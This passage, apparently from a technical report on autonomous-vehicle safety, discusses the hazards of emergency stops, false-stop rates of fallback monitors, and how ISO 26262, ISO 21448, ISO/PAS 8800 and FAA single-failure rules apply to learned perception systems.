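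Stopping takes longer and has its own dangers. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 7.5 m/s², and the driver 30 m behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The second car covers 45 m before it starts to brake, which is 15 m more than the gap, so the cars collide. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² gives the driver behind more time, but the stop then takes 15 seconds and 225 m. Meanwhile, the car needs sensors good enough to stay in its lane and avoid whatever is ahead. After the stop, it may be in a live traffic lane, as in the two fatal Tesla crashes mentioned earlier, although the reason for those stops is not public.

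*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same argument for robots. A fixed arm can usually stop at once, but a balancing robot may fall if it stops, and a robot holding a hot object may first need to put it down. The survey therefore recommends a response suited to the task, such as a controlled retreat, and enough reserve power to carry it out. It also recommends force limits and collision protection that work without the main model and that the model cannot override.

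False stops can cancel the benefit of a fallback. Suppose dangerous silent faults occur once in a million hours, and one in ten would cause a crash if the car did nothing. Suppose also that the monitor stops a healthy car once in 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a crash. The faults and the false stops would each cause one crash in ten million hours, so the monitor would cause as many crashes as it could prevent at most.

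Different perception systems disagree often, which makes false stops hard to avoid. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews a design that switches to a fallback when the normal and safety perception systems differ. The design's main drawback is that many insignificant differences can trigger the switch and stop the car. A less sensitive trigger misses more real faults, and the fallback cannot help with those. Lanegger and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed about half of the failures in its tests.

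### What the rules require

Three ISO documents apply to the problem in road vehicles. For the strictest safety level, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sets two targets for hardware:

- **Single-point fault metric, at least 99 per cent.** This is the share of the hardware's total fault rate that cannot directly cause a dangerous failure, either because the faults are harmless or because a safety mechanism covers them. If the hardware has one fault in a million hours, at most one in a hundred million hours may be directly dangerous.
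- **Latent-fault metric, at least 90 per cent.** Of the remaining fault rate, this is the share that does not stay hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous. A backup that has failed unnoticed counts against this target.

Both metrics count random hardware faults, which include neither a dirty LiDAR cover nor a network that ignores the radar. A system could therefore meet both targets and still drive into the lorry. ISO 26262 also requires an analysis of common causes where a design relies on independence, but a single fusion network does not rely on it.

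ISO 21448, the companion standard from 2022, covers systems with no malfunction, so it is closer to the problem. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends safety work to AI in road vehicles, including its training data and the evidence for its performance. A test of what happens when each sensor fails silently would fit under either document, but neither appears to require one by name. Aslam and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rely on detailed requirements that nobody can write for learned perception, and that the car industry has no standard procedure for showing that such perception is safe.

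The US aviation regulator is stricter about single failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, requires that a failure that would probably destroy an airliner be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. An encyclopedia article on the accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, gives "extremely improbable" as less than one in a billion flight hours. The illustrative two-channel system with 2 per cent common causes would have a failure rate 20 times that limit.

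The rule also covers hidden failures. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that more redundancy is impractical, that a catastrophe remains unlikely once the hidden failure has occurred, and that the combined probability of the hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000. Without a check, a backup that fails once in a million hours reaches this limit after 1,000 hours, and one that fails once in 10,000 hours reaches it after 10. Any inspections needed to stay within the limits become part of the aircraft's mandatory maintenance.

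The rule does not mention learned dependence, but a car judged by it would fail if one silent LiDAR fault could cause a fatal crash, however rare the fault. The outcome still depends on how the manufacturer classifies the failure, and that classification can rest on a wrong assumption, such as the three-second pilot response assumed for the 737 MAX. To classify the failure in a learned system, the manufacturer would first have to feed the network plausible but wrong data from each sensor and measure what the vehicle does.
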